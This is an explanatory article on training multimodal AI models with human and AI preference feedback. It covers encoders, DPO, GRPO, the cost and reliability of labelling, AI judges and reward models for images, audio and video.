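# Training multimodal AI models on human feedback: what images, audio and video add to preference learning

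## Post-training, preferences and multimodal models: the basics

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text together with images, audio or video. Developers build such models in two phases. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, pictures and recordings. In post-training, developers shape how the model responds to people, including whether it answers the question, how long its answers are, and whether it describes what is in a photograph or something that merely sounds likely. Human feedback is one of the main kinds of data used in post-training. People judge responses, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they preferred.

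Researchers first tried learning from human preferences on simulated robots and Atari games. It became a standard method for language models after 2022, when OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued a text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times its size. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Multimodal models fail in the same way when they hallucinate, stating something that the image, audio or video does not support, but these sources take more work to check than text.

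### How pixels and sound reach a language model

A language model works on tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of a word. It replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers, and does all further computation on embeddings. It can therefore also process an image that has been converted into embeddings of the right length. In most current models, a separate neural network called an encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A small connector then maps those lists into the language model's embedding space. The language model processes the image embeddings and the embeddings of the user's question as one sequence.

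Sound is processed in a similar way. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a system that resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements a second and computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The first layers of the encoder shrink these 100 columns a second sixteenfold, so the language model receives 6.25 audio tokens for every second of sound. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a model that compresses speech to 10 tokens a second, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes one that uses 25. At these three rates, a minute of speech becomes 375, 600 or 1,500 tokens. Lower rates require less computation, but if compression removes a slight hesitation in a voice, later training cannot teach the model to respond to it.

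Video takes far more tokens than audio. The Qwen3.5-Omni model can hold about 256,000 tokens at once, which is enough for ten hours of audio but only 400 seconds of video, even at one frame a second. On those figures, a second of video takes about 90 times as many tokens as a second of audio. Developers reduce the number of tokens where they can. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model designs, describes an open model that uses 256 tokens for a detailed patch of an image and 64 for plain background, which halves the total.

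Some designs instead convert images and sound into discrete tokens, which are numbered entries from a fixed list called a codebook. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, the tokenizer picks a codebook entry for a piece of the image, encodes the leftover error with a second entry, and repeats this through several levels. A paired decoder turns the tokens back into an image. One model can then read and produce text, images and speech by predicting the next token. An and colleagues warn that converting a continuous signal into a finite vocabulary always loses some detail. Developers disagree about how much this matters. The LongCat team reports image understanding on a par with specialised models that keep continuous embeddings, while the HyperCLOVA developers feed their model discrete tokens and continuous embeddings side by side. *Tuna-2* (2026) instead drops the pretrained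 vision encoder and works directly from pixels.

Models that speak often use separate networks for wording and sound. In Qwen3.5-Omni, the Thinker writes the text of the answer. The Talker takes that text and the Thinker's internal representations and predicts speech tokens, which a small network converts into a waveform. MiniCPM-o 4.5 also has its main language model generate only text, because keeping up with human speech takes only three or four text tokens a second, compared with typically about 25 speech tokens. Complaints about what the assistant said therefore concern a different network from complaints about how it sounded.

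### From examples to preferences

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce those responses token by token. The training loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the example response. In a multimodal example, each probability depends on the image or recording as well as the instruction and the preceding tokens. Developers may update the whole model or only a part, such as the connector. InstructGPT's training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts.

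A model trained only to imitate correct descriptions never sees a fluent but wrong description marked as wrong. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, for images in particular, the imitation objective cannot fully measure whether a response is faithful to the evidence. Even so, *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most leading multimodal models of early 2025 stopped at supervised fine-tuning. That has changed quickly. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, September 2026) describes a model that first learns from the outputs of several specialist models, each already trained with reinforcement learning, and then goes through a further round of reinforcement learning across text, vision and audio.

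Training that goes beyond imitation usually relies on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gave six to 36 pairs per ranking, and covered 33,000 prompts. Their judgements were noisy, as two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons even though they were comparing only text.

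A reward model turns the pairs into a score for any response. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model, remove its last layer, and put in its place one that outputs a single number. To train that number they need a link between scores and choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With equal scores the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. A two-point gap gives 88% and a three-point gap gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the human's choice. It is 0.31 if the chosen response is a point ahead and 1.31 if it is a point behind.

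The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to every response about one photograph, but not to responses about another, would therefore not change any prediction. This means that comparisons within a prompt cannot show that a score of 4 means the same thing for different images.

### Training the policy

The next step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this step.

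Left alone, this process goes wrong. A reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those people compared, and a policy that chases the score will wander to strange responses that score well by accident. Developers therefore subtract a drift penalty from the reward:

reward − β × log( probability under the policy / probability under the starting model )

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. This average is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The number β sets how strongly moving away is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy where the reward model can still score responses reliably, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

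For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO compares each outcome with an expected outcome and raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected. It also clips each update to remove any benefit from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one step, while the drift penalty limits the total change over training. Another network, called the value model or critic, estimates the expected outcome. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this network adds computation and memory on top of the reward model and the policy. Long video inputs increase both the computation and the memory needed.

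**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** does away with the reward model and the critic. In plain words, it takes each preference pair and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the starting model, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the penalised reward above. The best possible policy for that reward has a known form: the starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives the reward as β times the log ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only gaps between scores for the same prompt, so that last term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

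loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is a probability under the policy, π₀ is the same probability under the starting model, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), the Bradley-Terry curve again. Suppose β is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The bracket has to reach 10 to give the 73% that goes with a score gap of 1, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 22,000. Over a response of 200 tokens, a rise of about 5% in the probability of each token is enough.

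The multimodal version keeps the same algebra but conditions every probability on the image, audio or video as well as the text. The loss doesn't force the policy to use that extra input, and the policy may reach a low loss by learning a pattern in the wording alone (a text-only shortcut). DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas PPO keeps sampling new ones as the policy changes. In the original experiments, on text models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. Qwen3.5-Omni's developers now use DPO to train the Talker, which produces the model's voice, on pairs that human annotators marked in several languages.

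**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** still uses reinforcement learning and removes only the critic. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer is scored relative to the others in its group. For example, the prompt might be a photograph of a bar chart with a question about the tallest bar, and one of four sampled answers might be right. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the group provides no learning signal.

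*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics in text. It used 64 answers to each question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs generally need far more samples per prompt than PPO, because GRPO judges each answer only against the others in its group. DeepSeek's version kept a drift penalty. Some later recipes omit it, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to let the policy explore. Both train on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The case for the penalty is weaker there because a check against a known answer, unlike a learned reward model, does not lose accuracy as the policy drifts.

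### Where the modality comes in

An image or a sound can enter preference learning through the prompt, the response or the feedback.

When a traveller photographs a station timetable and asks when the last train leaves, the prompt includes an image but the answer is ordinary text. The methods above carry over directly, but a judge has to see the timetable as well as the two answers to tell which is better. Spoken prompts add another difficulty, because a model can give a worse answer to a request when it is spoken than when it is typed. The Qwen Team found a substantial gap of this kind in Qwen3.5-Omni and narrowed it by using the model's answer to the typed question as the training target for the spoken one.

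When a parent asks a voice assistant to read a bedtime story, the response itself is audio. Two readings of the same words can differ in pace, warmth and pronunciation, which the parent would judge but a transcript leaves out. A single preference between two recordings also doesn't show which of those qualities decided it, or at which moment. This credit assignment problem gets worse as the output gets longer. The mathematics may need to change too, because DPO requires a probability for each output. A model that predicts discrete speech or image tokens provides one, but it is harder to get from a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from a random image step by step.

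In the third case, a cook asks a kitchen assistant for the next step, hears the wrong one, and says "no, no, the sauce" in a tired voice. The feedback is a recording, and nobody has marked a response as chosen or rejected. Before any of the formulas can be used, a person or a model has to work out from the words, tone and timing what the cook objected to, and any mistake in doing so becomes an error in the label. A recording of someone's kitchen also raises questions of consent that a click on a thumbs-up button does not.

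One conversation can involve all three, above all in full-duplex speech, where the model listens while it talks.

### What counts as feedback

Ratings score a single response. OpenAI's labellers gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and ticked yes-or-no boxes, including one for hallucination. Ratings show how good a response is as well as whether it beats another, but one person's 5 may be another person's 3. Comparisons avoid that problem, and they work with Bradley-Terry and DPO without conversion. However, they don't measure absolute quality, so one answer still wins even if both misread the timetable.

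Corrections carry more information per label. In RLHF-V, an early multimodal project, annotators marked the passages of a response that the image did not support and rewrote them. The rewritten version was the chosen response and the original was the rejected one, so the two differed only where the model had gone wrong. The loss gave those passages extra weight. Yu and colleagues report using just 1,400 such corrections. Correcting responses is slower, because the annotator has to know the right answer.

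People give implicit feedback without intending to rate anything, for example when they repeat a question, interrupt, frown or close the app. These signals accumulate without extra effort from users, but they are ambiguous. Someone may repeat a question because the answer was wrong or because a passing lorry drowned it out. Implicit feedback and deliberate ratings are both interaction signals, meaning anything a person does while using a model that carries information about its quality.

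A verifiable reward comes from a program instead of a preference judgment. The program compares the model's final answer with a known one, such as the departure time printed on the timetable, and returns 1 or 0, sometimes with a small bonus for the right format. This kind of reward is well suited to GRPO. It works only for questions with a checkable answer, and a model that correctly guesses the time from patterns in its training data gets the same reward as one that reads the photograph.

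The judge may also be another model, whose ratings, comparisons or written criticism are called AI feedback. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* explains that AI feedback is more appealing for multimodal data than for text, because human annotators have to inspect the visual evidence before they judge and may still judge inconsistently. An AI judge also has to inspect the evidence, and can misread it.

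Developers now mix these sources. The reinforcement learning stage of *Qwen3.8-Omni* rewards both correct answers and good interaction, such as natural replies to spoken questions and a consistent persona over a long conversation. For long tasks with software tools, its rewards depend on what the tools produced, not on the model's report that it finished.

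## Labelling preferences about images, audio and video

A rater who compares two answers about a photograph has to check every claim against the photograph, and a long answer may make a dozen claims. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the answers its annotators corrected averaged 64 words and 2.65 rewritten passages. About 41% of the errors concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Most of the text was right, so a single rating of the whole answer would have given little idea of where the errors were.

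A rater can skim text but has to play a recording. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, showed one group of raters pairs of chatbot answers as text and played another group the same answers in a synthetic voice. A judgement took 79 seconds on average for text and 136 seconds for audio. Raters have to hear clips one after the other, and they tended to favour the second answer. The text group did too, because it also saw the answers one after the other. In 23% of the audio trials, raters went back to the first clip after hearing the second.

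One recording can also have the better answer but the worse sound, and a single preference label doesn't show this. Broukhim and colleagues asked listeners to rate sound quality separately from the answer. Listeners gave higher answer ratings to clips they thought sounded better, even though the same synthetic voice read every clip. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a data set that spans images, video and audio, required annotators to name the aspect in which one response was better, such as relevance, coherence or visual quality. This makes the label more useful, but annotators have to make an extra decision for every comparison.

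### How long 10,000 comparisons take

Suppose one rater judges each of 10,000 pairs, and needs 40 seconds to read the question and enter a judgement whatever the medium. The remaining time depends on the material:

- **Text.** Each answer has 75 words, roughly what a speaker gets through in 30 seconds. Reading both takes 40 seconds.
- **Audio.** The answers are two 30-second clips. The rater plays both in full and replays one of them in a quarter of cases.
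- **Video.** The question is about a three-minute clip and the two answers are text. The rater watches the clip once, reads the answers, and replays a minute of the clip to check details.

| Material | Seconds per comparison | Rater hours for 10,000 | Cost at $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 + 40 = 80 | 222 | $2,667 |
| 30-second audio clips | 40 + 60 + 7.5 = 107.5 | 299 | $3,583 |
| Three-minute video | 40 + 40 + 180 + 60 = 320 | 889 | $10,667 |

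The hourly rate is what Broukhim and colleagues paid. The text estimate is close to the time they measured, but the audio estimate is probably low. At the 136 seconds they measured per audio pair, the total would be 378 hours. If the model generates videos, the rater has to watch two per comparison, and the total exceeds 1,100 hours, not counting replays. All these estimates assume that only one person rates each pair.

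Ranking several answers at once spreads the viewing time over several comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *MM-RLHF* that a single image question with long answers took their annotators over eight minutes on average. With four answers to rank, that yields up to six pairs, or about 80 seconds a pair. For *You Only Judge Once* (2026), people ranked eight answers to each image question, which gives 28 pairs from one viewing of the picture. But these pairs are not independent, because a rater who misreads the picture will mislabel every pair that depends on the misread detail.

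### Correcting an answer or ranking it

The RLHF-V project began because people have trouble ranking long answers. One description of a kitchen might give the wrong time on the clock but the right number of chairs, while another does the reverse. Raters then disagree about which is better, and even a clear ranking doesn't give the model the correct time, as a correction would. Annotators corrected 1,400 answers that Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, had given to questions about images and requests to describe them.

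Ordinary DPO counts every token equally. To give the corrected passages more weight, Yu and colleagues replaced the log probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

score = (1/N) × [ sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of log p over corrected tokens ]

p is the probability of a token given the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which stops longer answers from scoring higher just for being long. The team set γ to 5. In an answer of 80 tokens with 10 in corrected passages, those 10 make up 12.5% of the tokens but carry 42% (50/120) of the weight.

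The researchers then had people check the trained model's answers to 146 test prompts. The share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The 34.8% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is the relative fall for hallucinated objects only.

Part of this improvement came from fine-tuning the model on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with human answers, which alone brought the rate of any hallucination down to 65.1%. Adding plain DPO on the corrections brought it to 57.5%. The extra weight on corrected passages accounts for the last two points, or about three answers out of 146, and it came with fewer position errors but more number errors. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 did not reduce object hallucinations (34.3%), so the improvement there came from the corrections.

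To compare corrections with rankings, the same team trained Muffin on 2,200 comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier data set in which annotators picked the better of two whole answers. About 200 corrections reduced hallucination as much as the 2,200 comparisons did. The test was not quite even, because the corrections addressed Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons used another model's answers. When the team used the corrections to train LLaVA instead, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. Part of the advantage therefore probably comes from labelling the mistakes of the model being trained, not from using corrections instead of rankings.

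Corrections cover less than rankings, because rewriting false statements doesn't address useful details the answer left out. Some forms of feedback fall between the two. The survey by Yu and colleagues lists M-HalDetect, which has 16,000 examples with labels that mark hallucinations clause by clause. In a recording, an annotator can mark when something went wrong.

MM-RLHF is much larger, with 120,000 ranked pairs against 10,000 in LLaVA-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues started from 10 million questions, grouped them by the similarity of their images, and drew about 30,000 from across the groups. Of these, 4,235 were about videos and 1,999 about safety. Four models answered each image question and three answered each video question. More than 50 annotators then spent two months on the labels. They scored each answer on three dimensions:

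- helpfulness, meaning whether the answer follows the instructions and helps the user understand the image or task;
- faithfulness, meaning whether the objects, attributes and relationships it describes match what the image shows;
- ethics, which covers safety, privacy, fairness and harm.

The annotators also wrote down their reasons and ranked the answers overall. Eight researchers in the field checked the work periodically and sent poor labels back to be redone. Such checks catch careless work, but they do not measure how often two careful annotators would give the same ranking.

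DPO normally can't use ties, so the annotators wrote a correct answer when all the answers were equally bad and deliberately added an error to one when all were equally good. At eight minutes each, the 9,575 long questions alone would have taken about 1,280 hours.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs, using a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner. Its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, and its win rate in a conversation test rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Its perception scores changed much less. On Video-MME, a test of video understanding, the score without captions moved from 58.29% to 58.33%, and on one of the hallucination tests the share of hallucinated answers stayed at 38.5%. The team kept the vision encoder fixed, so training could change only how the model used the encoder's output.

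### Labels from an AI judge

AI feedback avoids most of this labour. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, collected 82,400 instructions about images and had at least four of twelve models answer each one. They then asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, to score every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and to give reasons. This produced 399,400 pairs of answers, in which the answer with the higher average score counted as the better one.

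Scoring four answers to one instruction cost about $0.004. The paper's cost table lists a human label in LLaVA-RLHF at $0.50, which is 125 times as much, but the paper gives the factor as 45 elsewhere. With either factor, cost no longer limits the size of the data set.

GPT-4V's scores reflected more than answer length. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that treated the longest answer as the best, its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 35.9 to 32.8. Training on GPT-4V's scores instead raised it to 37.4. They also compared 1,400 of their pairs with the RLHF-V corrections. GPT-4V's pairs improved general perception more, while the human corrections reduced hallucination more but lowered scores on tests of reasoning and combined skills.

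GPT-4V also made mistakes as a judge. Some of its disagreements with people came from misreading the image, and Li and colleagues warn that it may favour long, inaccurate answers. Its helpfulness and faithfulness scores had almost the same distribution, which they take as a sign that it gave answers credit for accuracy when they seemed helpful. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a geometry question lacked the information needed to find a length. The human annotators noticed this, but GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gave its top rank to an answer that calculated a length anyway.

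#### Checking one claim at a time

Judging a long answer in one go is hard for a model as well as for a person. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, divide the task into smaller ones:

1. A model answers the same prompt several times under identical settings, with only the random seed changed. The answers therefore resemble each other in style and differ mainly in content.
2. A language model splits each answer into factual claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20", and leaves out opinions.
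3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, which a vision-language model answers by looking at the image. If "no" gets a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
4. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims, and the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one in a pair.

People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, against 66.7% when the same labeller judged whole answers. The method works with open models. In the main experiment, it cut the share of LLaVA 1.5's image descriptions that contained hallucinated objects from 54.5% to 10.5%. The larger model that supplied the labels scored 12.6% on the same test. A trained model can do better than its labeller because answering a question about a clock is easier than writing a whole error-free description. Developers soon used the method to reduce hallucination in released models, including one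 small enough for a phone, described in *MiniCPM-V* (2024).

*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) records where each error occurs in an answer. ChatGPT extracts the claims in each part of a sentence and sorts them by whether they concern an object's existence, its attributes or relations between objects. LLaVA 1.5 checks each claim against the image, and one false claim is enough to mark that part of the sentence. Three reward models, one for each type of error, learn from these marks. During reinforcement learning with PPO, they give a reward at the end of every part, which makes credit assignment easier than a single reward for the whole answer. On a standard test, the trained model hallucinated in 36% of its answers, compared with 60% for a version that used a single reward model for whole answers, also trained on AI labels.

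Counting false claims treats all errors as equally serious, so a napkin of the wrong colour counts as much as a pedestrian who is not there. It also gives no credit for useful detail, and it can favour vague answers because they make few claims that could be rejected. RLAIF-V balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers to within a word on average, but this does not rule out favouring vague answers, since an answer of any length can be vague.

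Jing and Du accept that their checker, LLaVA 1.5, may itself hallucinate, but argue that short yes-or-no answers make this less likely. In one of their own tests, however, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time when asked whether various objects were present in images, and was right about half the time. LLaVA 1.5 is a later model that does much better on such questions, but a checker that said "yes" as often as the original would approve almost every claim.

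#### Making a bad answer on purpose

Another approach avoids comparing answers. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called POVID, which took 17,000 questions and answers from LLaVA's training data and treated the existing answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V then rewrote each answer to include plausible mistakes. It added objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, changed how things related to each other, or altered attributes such as colour. In one example, two men are in a small boat and one is watching television. GPT-4V changed the description so that the men have fishing poles and both are watching. For questions that need reasoning, GPT-4V put errors into the steps and changed the final answer where the new steps required it.

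GPT-4V's invented mistakes may differ from those the trained model would make, so POVID adds a second source of rejected text during training. It adds random noise to the image but keeps it recognisable to a person. At each position in the correct answer, it then takes the model's most likely next word, given the noisy image and the preceding correct words. For a picture of a knife and a plate, the model continued "there are a knife and" with "fork" once the image was noisy, probably because knives and forks so often occur together in the training text. The rejected answers therefore reflect the model's own tendencies and change with them during training.

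Inserting mistakes into an existing answer removes the need to judge the pair, because the altered answer is worse by construction. But the original answer has to be right. RLHF-V points out that GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote most of the training sets that supply such answers, including LLaVA's, from text annotations of the images, and that this introduces hallucinations. Any hallucination in an original answer is then labelled as part of the preferred one. The inserted mistakes may also leave traces in the wording, which would let the model learn to recognise the worse answer from the text alone.

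#### What the judge cannot perceive

A judge can only guess about details it cannot perceive. If it cannot read the small print on the timetable, splitting the answer into claims just gives it more to guess about. A judge that receives one video frame a second misses a screw that drops between two frames, and one that works from a transcript cannot tell a sarcastic "great" from a sincere one. Planting errors helps a little, because GPT-4V does not need to look for fishing poles that it has just added to the answer. But it can still only corrupt details that it has noticed or that the original answer mentions.

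The labeller's ability affects the trained model. In a comparison smaller than their main experiment, the RLAIF-V team replaced the usual labeller with a smaller one. Human agreement with the preference pairs fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. After training, 33.0% of the model's descriptions contained hallucinated objects, compared with 20.6% with the usual labeller.

AI models that judge speech have trouble with qualities that listeners hear easily. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) compares five AI judges with 15 listeners on pairs of clips in which one property of the speech differed. The listeners chose the clip with better naturalness and speech quality. They showed almost no preference for speech with richer content, but the judges consistently preferred it. Listeners were also fairly divided between happy and neutral voices, while three of the five judges clearly favoured the happy ones. Judges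 that explained their scores rarely named the emotion in the voice correctly. Training on the judges' labels could push a model towards wordier, more cheerful speech that people do not find better.

### How often raters and judges agree

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier results of 63% to 77% for text and 60% for music. For answers about images, Li and colleagues found 76% agreement between people on a sample of 200 pairs, and the same between people and GPT-4V. On a second sample, of prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, agreement was 69% between people and 71% between people and GPT-4V.

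The two kinds of label can differ in quality even when agreement is equal. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when several of them judge the same pair. A single AI judge repeats its mistakes across the whole data set, and the policy can learn them. These figures also can't be compared with the 96.7% from RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V found that people agreed with 92.3% of VLFeedback's pairs, while VLFeedback itself reports 76%, so the two papers were evidently measuring different things.

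Raw agreement also depends on luck. Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, 76% agreement gives a kappa of 0.52. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), three people listened to recordings and picked the better of two captions, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.41 to 0.45. For pairs of generated images, *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.68, with individual pairs of raters ranging from 0.41 to 0.87. That study used a version of kappa that counts some disagreements as smaller than others. It also gave raters a list of things to check, such as counts, colours and positions, and told them to ignore beauty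 and realism. This clearer task may explain the higher figure just as well as the difference in medium does.

For video, the closest figure to a rate of agreement between people comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o's choices with the final human ranking. GPT-4o picked the human-preferred answer in 80% of pairs, but the pairs came from only ten video questions. Across all types of question it did so in 74% of pairs, with 95% for long answers about images and 56% for short ones.

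Broukhim and colleagues kept the content the same and changed only the medium. They measured the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers and not from the raters or from noise. For a single rater it was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text, a difference that could be due to chance. Both values count as poor. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is approximately:

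k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability is 0.64 with four listeners and 0.80 with nine, which counts as good. Judging audio is slower than judging text, but not clearly less reliable. Using nine raters per pair would increase the time for audio clips from the 299 hours in the table above to about 2,700.

Collecting preferences on transcripts would save that time, but those preferences may not match the ones people form when listening. In the same study, the text panel and the audio panel preferred the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts. Some of these reversals must be noise, since many pairs were close and agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear preferences. But a statistical test showed that the medium also shifted preferences in different directions on different prompts. The preferred answer changed for 68% of prompts that made sense only with the preceding turn of conversation,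 compared with 35% of self-contained ones. Length raised ratings less in audio than in text. Listeners also chose winners on smaller rating differences, averaging 28 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 42 for readers. If developers used the same rule to turn audio ratings into preference pairs as they use for text, they would therefore discard many real preferences. All the main results come from one synthetic voice reading answers written for the page, so results might differ for natural speech.

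AI judges of speech agree with people moderately well. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for generated conversations with several speakers, compares an automated judge with human listeners on six qualities. The judge agreed with individual listeners 65% to 73% of the time, and with the most common human label 66% to 82% of the time. The scoring inflates these figures because it gives half a point when only one side calls a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would get at least 50%.

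*SpeechCritic* (2026) argues that developers should report human agreement next to a judge's accuracy, because 70% accuracy means something different when people nearly always agree than when they often differ. Human agreement is difficult to measure with a small panel. To test one rater against the rest of a panel of three, researchers leave that rater's vote out. If the vote was two to one and the rater was in the majority, the other two are now split, and the rater appears less reliable than when their own vote was counted.

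Broukhim and colleagues also had AI models rate the answers, and they conclude that AI ratings can stand in for human ones. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human averages by about 12 points for audio and 14 for text, but these figures are weak evidence for or against that conclusion. The paper's averages imply that GPT-4o rated answers about 10 points higher than people did in both media, and a constant shift like that doesn't change which of two answers is rated higher.

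People agreed with each other more on pairs to which the AI gave very different ratings. The same pattern held for ratings from two newer models, from Google and Alibaba. A single human rating matched the full panel's choice on 76% to 78% of prompts where the gap between the AI's ratings was widest, but on only 49% to 52%, no better than chance, where it was narrowest. The authors suggest assigning two raters to pairs with a wide gap and three to the rest, which saves about a third of the human ratings on the wide-gap pairs.

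## Reward models for images, audio and video

During reinforcement learning, a multimodal reward model has to evaluate whether a new answer fits a photograph or recording that was not in its training data. Developers build two main types. A scoring reward model gives each response a number, while a generative reward model writes a comparison of two responses and then picks the better one.

### Scoring reward models

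A developer can turn a multimodal language model into a scoring reward model in four steps:

1. Put the image, the question and one answer into a single sequence of embeddings.
2. Run the model, which computes a list of numbers for each position from that position and the ones before it. The list at the last position can therefore reflect the image, the question and the whole answer.
3. Replace the layer that would turn this last list into probabilities for the next word with a new layer, the reward head, which turns it into a single score.
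4. Do the same for the other answer in the pair, and use the Bradley-Terry loss to push the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

*Omni-Reward* built Omni-RewardModel-BT in this way from MiniCPM-o 2.6, a model that accepts images and sound. Training on 317,000 pairs updated the language model and the reward head but kept the vision and audio encoders fixed, so the reward model could not learn to use details that the encoders failed to capture.

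A scoring model is fast because it needs only one pass per response. But it outputs a score without an explanation, so a developer can't tell whether a low score means the response was wrong about the image or just badly written.

### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps its word-prediction layer. Its prompt contains the image, the question, both answers and an instruction to compare them. The simplest versions output just "1" or "2", and newer ones write a critique first.

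Among general-purpose models not trained as judges, writing a critique mainly helps the weaker ones. *Omni-Reward* reports that it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-4 model from 42.4% to 47.4%, but lowered that of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 66.4% to 64.1%. Seeing both answers together mattered much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 53.3% when it had to score each answer separately.

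Reinforcement learning can improve the critiques without anyone writing example critiques. In *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the model writes eight critiques of each pair. A critique earns one point for following the required format and one for naming the answer that the label marks as better. If all eight follow the format and six name the right answer, the average reward is 1.75, and GRPO gives each correct critique an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

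This is a verifiable reward, but it checks only the verdict. With two answers to choose from, a critique full of errors still reaches the right verdict half the time by chance. *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a term for whether the reasoning supports the verdict. A well-formatted critique earns 2 points if the verdict is correct and the reasoning supports it, 1 if the verdict is correct but the reasoning doesn't support it, and 0.5 if the verdict is wrong.

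#### Learning to judge from text first

MSRL starts with text because labelled preference pairs are plentiful for text but scarce for images and video. It first trains the reward model to imitate 40,000 written critiques, then uses reinforcement learning on 400,000 text-only pairs. The next stage uses 20,000 pairs about images and videos but replaces each image or clip with a caption written by GPT-5, so the model trains on multimodal tasks while its input is still text.

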